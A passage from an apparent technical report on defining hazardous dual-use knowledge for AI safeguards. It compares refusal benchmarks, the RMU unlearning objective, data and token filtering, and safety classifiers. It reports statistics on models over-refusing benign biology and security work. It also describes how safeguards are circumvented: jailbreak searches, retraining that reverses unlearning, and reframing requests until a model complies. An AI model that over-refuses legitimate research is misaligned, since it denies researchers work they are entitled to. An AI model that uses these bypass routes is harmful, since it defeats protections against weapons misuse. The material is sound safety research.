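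The benchmark scores each of 19 models by Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the main version, this is the share of dual-use prompts the model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A second version replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. These prompts meet the conditions described earlier, have the explicit aim of making something more harmful, and request a procedure, so their labels combine all three definitions.

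| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse set refused | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
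| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answers most questions about dangerous organisms and refuses nearly all the plainly harmful ones. This is a serious failure under a topic-level definition and close to ideal under a narrower one. The same behaviour ranks it eighth of 19 models on the dual-use version of the J score, which the *RefusalBench* paper relies on, and second on the should-refuse version, which the online leaderboard uses. Anyone quoting a J score therefore has to specify the version.

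The narrower view is more convincing here, because the dual-use label covers some plainly protective work. A protein that binds a toxin may neutralise it. Wintermute and colleagues count their cobra-toxin task as routine research, but RefusalBench's toxin rule would put it in the dual-use tier, where a refusal raises the model's score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged or incomplete answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, which don't count as refusals in the scoring. Under a step-level definition, a model should leave out the critical detail. The judges recorded only that something substantive was missing, so it's unclear whether the missing part was the hazardous one.

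Refusals also depended on the type of task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about designing enzymes, although every target was a harmless human protein. A sensible step-level rule would consider both the operation and the material, but here the operation alone seems to have been enough to trigger refusals. For borderline organisms, the models refused 35% of requests for bioinformatics scripts, the closest match to the influenza question, but 100% of requests for every other kind of task. Anthropic's safeguards therefore didn't follow a pure topic rule. GPT-5.5 showed roughly the reverse pattern, refusing scripting requests more often than structure prediction.

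On these figures, a stricter model is not necessarily safer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.6, which already refused 100% of dual-use prompts. The leaderboard lists a 57% refusal rate on benign prompts for the later Opus 4.8, though the panel of judges was partly different.

J gives the two error rates equal weight, which amounts to setting M at about 20,000 when only 50 requests in a million are harmful. The invented topic rule would score 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 and the step rule 0.80 − 0.005 = 0.795. Their scores are nearly equal, although the topic rule blocks 40 times as many legitimate requests.

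Chemistry has a comparable test with the same kind of labels, *onepot-Bench 0*. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to synthesise 282 molecules, of which 50 were benign and the rest were poisons, explosives, controlled drugs, chemical weapons and substances banned in sport. Most of the labels come from official lists. A further set contained 201 designer drugs. The score is √(c × q), where c is the share of benign requests the model answers and q is the average share it refuses across the other categories.

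GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the main set and Claude Fable 5 about 84%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly every controlled target but also about 95% of the benign ones, so it scored 23%. On the designer-drug set, Fable 5 scored about 80% and GPT-5.5 67%. Wang and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's lower score as poor generalisation to unfamiliar molecules. Some of the drop may instead come from the labels, because the set includes peptides and other enhancement compounds that are not controlled. GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides at its highest reasoning setting, which lowered its score.

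The index also gives each category equal weight, so refusing to help make a banned sports supplement counts as much as refusing to help make a chemical weapon. An uplift standard would distinguish between them. *Forbidden Science* (2025), an earlier test in which controlled substances made up 86% of the topics, notes a similar difference between asking about the effects of fentanyl and asking how to make a stronger version.

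The result most relevant to the process chemist comes from another part of the same benchmark, where Fable 5 refused between 38 and 75 of 800 questions about basic properties of molecules, such as their weight. Wang and colleagues work for a company that uses language models to automate chemistry, so they have a commercial reason to care about such refusals.

### A test that labels prompts by detail

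SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built BioTIER. BioTIER's labels come closer to a step-level definition because they separate prompts by level of detail, but they also depend partly on verified identity.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. A panel of three AI graders then judged whether each response contained the information the user had requested. A response that gave the information with warnings still counted as an answer.

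Refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their wrong refusals clustered in the themes closest to the risk boundary, which include harmless questions about virology, biosafety and biological weapons, like the historian's. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes this pattern to errors of judgement near the boundary, which a better definition of the boundary could reduce.

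A system can catch more hazardous prompts without blocking more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on the permitted prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. The change coincided with a new filter outside the model. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts fell from 67% to 52% over the same period, so any of these figures can go out of date within weeks.

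A two-point increase is small on a benchmark, but it would mean about 20,000 extra blocks per million requests. BioTIER's permitted set has only 144 prompts, so even a model that answered all of them might wrongly refuse up to about 2% of similar questions. The benchmark therefore couldn't reliably distinguish the invented intent rule's 2% from the step rule's 0.5%.

BioTIER and RefusalBench also report very different rates of wrong refusal. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench but no more than about 2% of the permitted prompts in BioTIER. The most likely explanation is that RefusalBench's prompts are requests for design protocols of the sort a protein engineer would want, while BioTIER's permitted prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. SecureBio's conclusion that few models refuse legitimate science may hold for students and general readers but not for specialists.

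Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one BioTIER theme, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. SecureBio has not named the theme publicly, for safety reasons. The scores can't show whether the developers' classifiers failed to recognise these requests, which would be a detection error, or whether the developers never considered them hazardous, which would be a definition error or a disagreement with SecureBio's experts about what counts as hazardous. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in the taxonomy or the analysis.

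DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, so an attacker whom one developer turns away can often get some answer from another developer's model. That lowers M, the harm from a miss, for the strict developer, but it is unclear by how much because the graders never checked whether the answers were correct.

### Hazards hidden in data files

Wintermute and colleagues label tasks in their benchmark as hidden hazards based on what the tasks would help to produce. This is close to a step-level definition in which the material decides the label. For each routine task, they cite a published study in which the work would have been relevant, so a model that refuses the task is stricter than the journals. They don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe.

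LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open-source safety classifiers by themselves on part of this benchmark. LatchBio makes software for biologists and helped create the benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards obstruct research. It ran 33 of the hidden-hazard tasks and 40 routine ones three times each, with the data files pasted into the prompts.

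Llama Guard 4, from Meta, caught 76% of the hidden hazards and refused 55% of the routine tasks. A classifier based on Nvidia's Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hidden hazards. Shieldstral, from Mistral, scores how strongly each request violates a policy. On average, it scored the routine tasks about 14 times higher than the hidden hazards (0.072 versus 0.005).

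That reversal is the most quotable result, but it could easily be due to chance, since there were only 73 tasks. When LatchBio compared a random threat with a random routine task, Shieldstral rated the threat as more dangerous 41% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It is safer to conclude that Shieldstral could not tell the two groups apart. The title also overstates what the test showed, because the test involved no attempt to produce a weapon and examined only one layer of a safety system.

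The classifiers' reasons are more revealing than their scores. Llama Guard 4 flagged routine research 34 times under its category for weapons of mass destruction, but flagged the hidden hazards under that category only three times. It caught most of the hazards under a category for code abuse, apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. Since it caught them for the wrong reason, there is little cause to expect the same success with a hazard described in plain prose.

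One mistake came partly from the written rule. LatchBio told two of the classifiers to flag anything that gives "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons or dual-use pathogens, and added that defensive work is safe if it provides no such uplift. One of the two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, refused a project to control malaria with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. It classed the project as defensive but refused it on the grounds that a specific engineering design gives meaningful uplift. This reading was not absurd, because the policy didn't specify uplift over what or for whom, and an uplift rule without a reference attacker leaves the classifier to choose one.

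Such refusals affect researchers. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, the other company behind the benchmark, describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as frustrating.

### Cybersecurity tests

In the nearest equivalent from computer security, Campbell and colleagues labelled prompts by who sent them. They counted every prompt from a sanctioned defence competition as legitimate. This is an intent-level label, because the same words from an intruder would have been a request for help with an attack. The models they tested refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "shell" and 11.2% of the rest. The incident responder can hardly describe a malware sample without such words. Because the test has no harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

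Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose labels of the opposite kind. They asked security experts to ignore the stated purpose of each request and rate its technical substance. One scale measures how much of an attack the model would carry out. Checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing, and searching it for vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any vulnerability found contributes meaningfully, and finding targets and running the exploit against them is nearly a whole attack. The administrator's and the incident responder's requests would both rate near the bottom of this scale.

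Purpose makes a poor label. In one example, three leading models refused a request to copy credentials from cloud storage and erase the logs, then complied when the same request came with a different introduction. Experts judged that the actions would carry out core steps of a theft either way.

Linder and colleagues also rate how often legitimate users make a given request, a base rate that none of the three definitions includes. If thousands of defenders ask something every day and attackers rarely do, blocking it hinders many defenders and stops almost no attackers. Blocking an operation that hardly any defender needs does much less harm. Two requests that would help an attacker equally can therefore warrant different decisions, and a developer could account for this by allowing more detail in answers to the common request than to the rare one.

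## What data filtering and unlearning can implement

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model has to classify text before anyone has asked a question, whereas a benchmark classifies requests. The developer can see the text's subject and how much procedural detail it contains, but not what a future user will want it for.

### From a written scope to changed weights

The developer first turns the scope into a forget set and a retain set (D_r in the earlier notation). With data filtering, the developer trains a new model without the forget set, while with unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further on an objective that disrupts its handling of the forget set and preserves its handling of the retain set. When the developer then tests either model, scores on questions inside the scope should fall to the level of guessing, and scores on other questions should not change.

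The wording of the scope can cause definition errors, and the sorting of documents can cause detection errors. Changing the weights can also cause errors, because a model doesn't store each document separately. Training that targets one body of text can damage knowledge that the developer never put in the forget set. This spillover is also a detection error, because the mistake is in how the developer applied the rule.

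### The objective of RMU

Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside WMDP in 2024. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

When a model reads a text, each of its layers converts every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU picks one fairly early layer and trains the model so that these activations become useless for hazardous text and stay the same for ordinary text. The objective has two parts:

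L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The terms have the following meanings:

- **M_updated(t)** is the list of activations that the model in training produces for token t at the chosen layer.
- **M_frozen(t)** is the same list from an untouched copy of the original model.
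- **u** is a random direction of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training.
- **c** sets how far along that direction the target lies, so c·u is a single point with no meaning.
- **‖ ‖²** is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.
- **α** sets how much preserving ordinary text counts against disrupting hazardous text. Li and colleagues used values between 350 and 1,600.

Training minimises L, so it pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same point and penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. The later layers then receive roughly the same oversized activations whatever the hazardous text contains, and can't extract anything from them. An earlier version of the method steered the activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues found that it worked because the activations became larger and that the direction hardly mattered,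 so they switched to a random one.

Only the choice of texts sets the scope of what RMU unlearns, because its formula has no term for subject, purpose or procedural step. A developer could give it texts on a topic or a collection of detailed procedures.

Li and colleagues in effect defined hazardous knowledge by topic for biology, while for cybersecurity they came close to a step-level definition with a threshold for detail. Their biology forget set consists of the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for relevant keywords, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 9. They instructed the model to look for enough technical detail to carry out an offensive operation, and not to count textbooks and general resources that lacked it.

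RMU's retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. General biology papers and programming material were also available, and would have represented the harmless side of the boundary much better. But RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar material tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. The training objective therefore protected knowledge of encyclopedia text but did not specifically protect the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous material.

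### What RMU removed in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
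| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

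RMU did much better than the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr. The most effective of the three on the biology questions lowered the score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the overall MMLU score by seven points.

Losses were severe in virology and computer security, but these are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the average makes the side effects look small. The MMLU questions in both subjects are introductory, and Li and colleagues had wanted to keep that knowledge. Yi-34B's virology score fell to the level of guessing, so the model would be no use to the clinician with an orthopoxvirus result or the vaccine developer with a weakened virus. The student who asks about mitochondria would probably notice little difference.

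The cybersecurity result is more informative about whether unlearning can remove only certain steps. The forget set contained passages chosen for their procedural detail, yet Yi-34B lost 38 points on general computer security. The retain set may be partly responsible for this broad loss, so the experiment doesn't prove that narrower removal is impossible.

More encouragingly, when Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, the chemistry scores hardly changed. Subjects that are far apart can evidently be separated in the weights.

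The RMU models' low scores on the WMDP biology questions probably reflect some lost ability to process such questions at all, as well as lost facts. The models scored between 31% and 34%, while *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, gets 46%. RMU's objective would lead one to expect such low scores, because it collapses all hazardous text to one point. *Forget What Comes Next* calls this collapse the most extreme way to achieve the objective's aim, and proposes a gentler objective that only stops a passage from helping to predict the next token. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU's random direction as unselective, and instead shifts the activations mainly along features that matter for the forget set.

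How thoroughly RMU removed the knowledge depends on what the attacker can do. Simple classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on the model's activations recovered answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Li and colleagues tried just one prompt for each subject in that test. But when they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model underlying Zephyr, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered.

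*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses RMU because RMU mostly changes activations along the few directions in which they already vary most. Li and colleagues reply that a company that keeps its weights private can avoid this problem by applying unlearning last, after any customer has finished customising the model. This is a reasonable answer for private models, but it doesn't help when anyone can download the weights.

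### Deep Ignorance

If knowledge left in a model's weights can return, a developer might do better to keep it out from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by filtering the training data.

The filter used WMDP to define its topic. The researchers had a language model read the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set and list their key terms, such as "pathogen". They then searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up more than 90% of the data, passed without further checks.

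Two filters then handled the flagged documents differently. The strong filter removed all of them, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. The weak filter also removed every flagged document from the main set, but it sent those in the final set to a classifier trained largely on expert-labelled examples to separate the WMDP topics from general biology. This reduced the share removed from the final set to 4.96%.

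The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much, and the way they applied the definition made that likely. Experts chose six topics, a model extracted keywords from papers on those topics, and any document containing two of the keywords was flagged. A news report about a hospital infection could contain two of them. The historian's sources on the Soviet programme would be more likely to be flagged, because the history of biological weapons is one of the six topics.

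Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, to limit the effect of tricks such as picking the longest answer. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model but slightly above models treated with circuit breaking, a form of further training that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text.

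The main result is that the filtered models resisted an attack in which the researchers trained them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens from the WMDP biology forget set. Earlier safeguards generally failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts unlearning, but it doesn't show that the knowledge can't be recovered. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could use far more computing power.

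Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers tested everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and saw no apparent loss outside biology. They also tested high-school and college biology, but left virology and medical genetics out of both measures because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP questions. The results therefore don't show how the filter affects work in virology, clinical medicine and vaccine development, where it is most likely to be a disadvantage.

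Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking interfered with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right paper gets limited extra help from a model that repeats its contents. This is true of looking up facts, but less so if the model can also explain the paper or apply it to a new problem.

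All of this implements a topic-level definition. The researchers also trained models on false biology in place of the removed text, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. The false text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a harmless article can contain one dangerous paragraph, and the filter must either remove the article or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from small fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through otherwise English documents.

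Training data can be filtered token by token. A classifier flags the tokens to filter, and the model is not trained to predict them. In one version, the model can still read the flagged tokens as context for the words that follow. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous knowledge to remove, and biology as the neighbouring knowledge to keep. They did this because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

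In experiments with models of 521 million parameters, filters of varying strictness removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same drop in performance on medicine, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on multiple-choice medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Their free-form answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and a quarter as coherent and relevant.

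Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model does. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The exact figure of 7,000 is doubtful because their models span about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the estimate seems to require extending the trend well below the smallest model they trained. The overall pattern is more certain, since both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew and token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size.

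Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models were about ten times as resistant to retraining as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. They tested the common worry that a model has to know about a danger to refuse to discuss it, and found that after refusal training, the filtered models handled medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

Token filtering removes smaller pieces of text, but it doesn't by itself narrow the definition of what to remove. Medicine is a large topic, and the medical test included virology, which Rathi and Radford counted among the subjects to remove. The experiment shows that a developer can separate one subject from a close neighbour more cleanly than before. Nobody has yet used the method to remove the hazardous details of a procedure while keeping a general account of it. It is the most plausible method for doing so because quantities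 and timings occupy short stretches of text, but the classifier would have to recognise them, which takes more expertise than recognising that a sentence is about medicine.

### Orthogonal boundary unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a method that tries to separate hazardous from harmless requests within a single subject. The method starts from pairs of requests in the same field, one hazardous and one harmless, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a repair works. It then searches for a change to the model's response to the hazardous request that can't affect its response to the harmless one.

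It works in four steps:

1. The developer runs the harmless requests through the model and records the activations that enter a given layer.
2. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which those activations lie. The developer keeps enough of them, as the columns of a matrix V, to account for 95% of the activations' squared size.
3. From these the developer builds the matrix P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. P deletes whatever lies along the protected directions and passes on the rest.
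4. The developer trains the model to become worse at predicting hazardous text, but replaces every change ΔW to the layer's weights with ΔW·P.

The weight change ΔW·P doesn't alter a layer's response to a harmless request if the request's activation h lies entirely along the protected directions, because then P·h = 0 and so ΔW·P·h = 0. For real requests the protection is only approximate, because up to 5% of the activation's squared size falls outside those directions. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions took up on average only 8% of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room for removing hazardous knowledge.

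Ronchetti tested four models of three to four billion parameters, using 519 pairs of requests from the ConceptGuard benchmark and the cybersecurity part of WMDP as stand-ins for real hazards. The table gives percentages before and after applying the trained version of the method.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
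| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

Qwen refused most of the hazardous requests that it used to answer, but it retained almost all its cybersecurity knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused anything to begin with, so the method had almost no refusals to strengthen. Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but also 20 points of general knowledge.

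All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless requests, but this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Granite, for example, kept answering almost every request after its accuracy on general-knowledge questions had fallen most of the way to the level of guessing.

Ronchetti also reports that Qwen did not recover over 100 steps of retraining on hazardous text, but in that test it had lost only about one percentage point of its WMDP score, so there was little to recover. The paper does not directly compare the method with RMU. So far, the method is better evidence for more precise refusal than for more precise forgetting.

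### Separable weights and scattered knowledge

Another approach is to decide in advance where in the network to store the hazardous knowledge. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer sets aside part of the network before training. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the developer directs the resulting changes to that part. After training, the developer can delete that part and keep the rest.

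Rathi and Radford note that gradient routing has one advantage over filtering, which depends on an outside classifier to find every relevant passage. Gradient routing also draws on what the model has learned, so knowledge from passages the classifier missed may, in principle, end up in the reserved part of the model, where similar material is already handled. The labels still determine the scope, so the method can't define hazardous knowledge more precisely than the people who wrote the labels did.

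All these methods should work better on knowledge concentrated in a few texts than on knowledge spread over many. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Goel and colleagues, in which existing unlearning methods struggled whenever the developer could not supply all the relevant training data. A specialised protocol may appear in a few dozen papers, which a developer can collect. The knowledge needed to work out why a cell culture has died is spread over thousands of papers, forum posts and student theses about ordinary work, and unlearning all of them would also remove most of the model's knowledge of laboratory biology.

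This favours step-level definitions more than the RMU results would suggest. The steps on such a list are hard to get elsewhere, so they usually appear in few documents, and the scarcest should be the easiest to filter out. But each document the filter misses matters more. If a procedure appears in 200 documents and the filter finds 99% of them, two remain, and Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might need only a few. Troubleshooting advice for a dangerous agent is a mixed case, because the agent rarely appears in the literature but most of the advice is common.

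### Rebuilding a missing step

Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a missing step from the knowledge it kept, so leaving out every text that describes the step doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. The risk is greatest for step-level removal, because developers remove only the step and deliberately keep everything around it.

Removing a procedural step from a model succeeds only if the model cannot work out the step from the knowledge it keeps. A model that reasons better can work out more from the same knowledge, so a forget set that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's, even if the filter makes no mistakes. The developer can respond by also removing some of the knowledge from which the model would derive the step. That knowledge is more general, so the scope of the removal widens, and if the developer keeps going, it will cover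 a whole topic.

How soon this happens depends on the kind of step. Only an experiment can settle some details, such as which of several growth conditions suits a particular virus. A model that hasn't seen the relevant paper has to guess, because it can't reliably work them out from textbook biology. Other steps follow from general principles. For example, how to exploit a given software flaw follows largely from how programs use memory, which every coding assistant has to know. A model that runs code can also test its guesses within seconds, while testing a guess about a virus requires a laboratory and may take days.

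Removal of single steps should therefore last longer in biology than in computer security. It should also last longer for the fine details of a method than for the choice of method, because general knowledge is often enough to infer which approaches are possible.

None of the experiments tests whether a strong model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. Li and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, Rathi and Radford and Ronchetti used models with at most about four billion parameters, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were not meant to compete even with others of their size. The experiments mostly test factual recall, so a model that can't recall a fact scores badly even if a stronger model could have worked it out. A better test would give a strong filtered model plenty of time, and perhaps a way to run experiments, to see whether it could recover what it was missing.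 Until then, the resistance figures apply to attackers who retrain a model and are little evidence of whether a model could recover the knowledge by reasoning.

### Why missing knowledge cannot depend on purpose

Training fixes a model's weights before any user arrives. The model then computes its answer from those weights and the request alone, which includes whatever users have said about themselves. If the weights lack a step and the model can't rebuild it, no request will produce that step unless it already contains it, whether the user is a vaccine developer or an attacker.

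If W does contain the step, developers can train the model to give or withhold it according to the apparent intent of the request, as OpenAI did with o3. This is refusal, which leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak or further training may bring it out. Because a model must contain the step to give it selectively, removing the step rules out this approach.

Orthogonal boundary unlearning taught Qwen to treat paired requests differently even though, as Ronchetti describes them, they differ mainly in what the user is trying to produce. This looks like a counterexample to the argument, but the method changed when the model refuses. It would have come close to removal by purpose if it had erased the facts behind the hazardous requests and kept everything the harmless ones needed, which it could hardly have done where two requests draw on the same fact.

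A developer can use authors' purposes to decide which documents to filter out or put in the forget set, removing a terrorist manual but keeping a vaccine paper. But an author's purpose doesn't show what a later reader will want the text for. If both documents contain the same procedure, the model learns it from the paper and can give it to anyone who asks.

### Two versions of a model, and knowledge behind a key

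Two arrangements seem to be exceptions to this conclusion. The simpler one is to keep two versions of the model. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could apply unlearning to the version ordinary users get and offer the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. The developer would have to verify who the approved users are and what they intend, much as banks do with their customers.

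Each version still treats all its users alike. A separate access rule determines whether the restricted or the full version answers, so any judgement about purpose happens in that rule, outside both models. This improves on a single restricted model because the virologist can get an answer. It gives up some of the security that removal was meant to provide, because the full weights exist and somebody could steal them. It also doesn't help developers who release their weights publicly, since publishing the full weights makes them available to everyone.

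With only two versions of a model, a toxicologist who needs help with organophosphates would also get the virology and exploit writing, unless the developer maintained a different version for each combination of subjects. Gradient routing could reduce that work by letting the developer reserve one part of the network for each hazardous subject and load only the parts a user has permission to use, though that permission would still have to be decided outside the weights.

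The other arrangement is to keep the knowledge out of the model and in a restricted database. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt. This is otherwise a weakness, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could use it to let its model consult a database of dual-use documents only when serving a trusted user. This allows much finer control than a second model. The company could give a vaccine developer access to the papers on one family of viruses and nothing else, record what the model looked up, and withdraw access the same day.

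It's less clear that the result would satisfy a specialist. The researchers designed their questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them using the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given. Explaining why a weakened virus grows poorly takes background knowledge that no single document supplies, and the filter may have removed much of it. A large enough library might make up for that, or the model might understand the library only as well as an outsider would. Nobody has published a comparison between a filtered model with a library and an unfiltered model on real specialist work.

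A secret password would protect hazardous knowledge much less securely than keeping that knowledge out of the model's weights. A developer could train a model to use its knowledge of virology only when the prompt contains the password, and to users without the password this might look the same as if the knowledge were absent. But the weights of every copy would still contain the virology, and an attacker with access to them could try to train the model to use it without the password.

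## What classifiers can implement

A safety classifier runs while people use the model, so it can use information that no training set contains: the request, the conversation so far, any uploaded files, the answer as the model writes it, and the account's past activity. Which of these the classifier reads largely determines which of the three definitions a developer can apply.

| What the check reads | Definition it suits | What it still lacks |
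|---|---|---|
| The request | Topic | How detailed the answer will be |
| Files, memory and search results | Topic, and the material that a step-level rule names | Which parts matter to the user |
| The answer as the model writes it | Step | What the user has already obtained |
| The whole conversation | Step, across several answers, with some evidence of purpose | Other conversations |
| The history of the account | Purpose | Other accounts, and the user's real aims |

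A request usually reveals its subject but not how detailed the answer will be, so only a classifier that reads the answer can apply Step(a) directly. Attached files also matter because a request may not name the material involved. In the hidden-hazard tasks of Wintermute and colleagues, for example, only the attached sequence shows that the protein is a toxin.

The better evidence of a user's purpose, such as a project split over many sessions, appears only in longer records. Only monitoring of conversations and accounts can therefore provide much evidence for applying a rule about purpose.

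### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and to restrict. A model without safety training then writes requests under each heading, with harmful and harmless answers, and another model discards any refusals. To produce more examples, the researchers translate and rephrase these and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then add ordinary harmless conversations and train a language model to separate harmful from harmless content.

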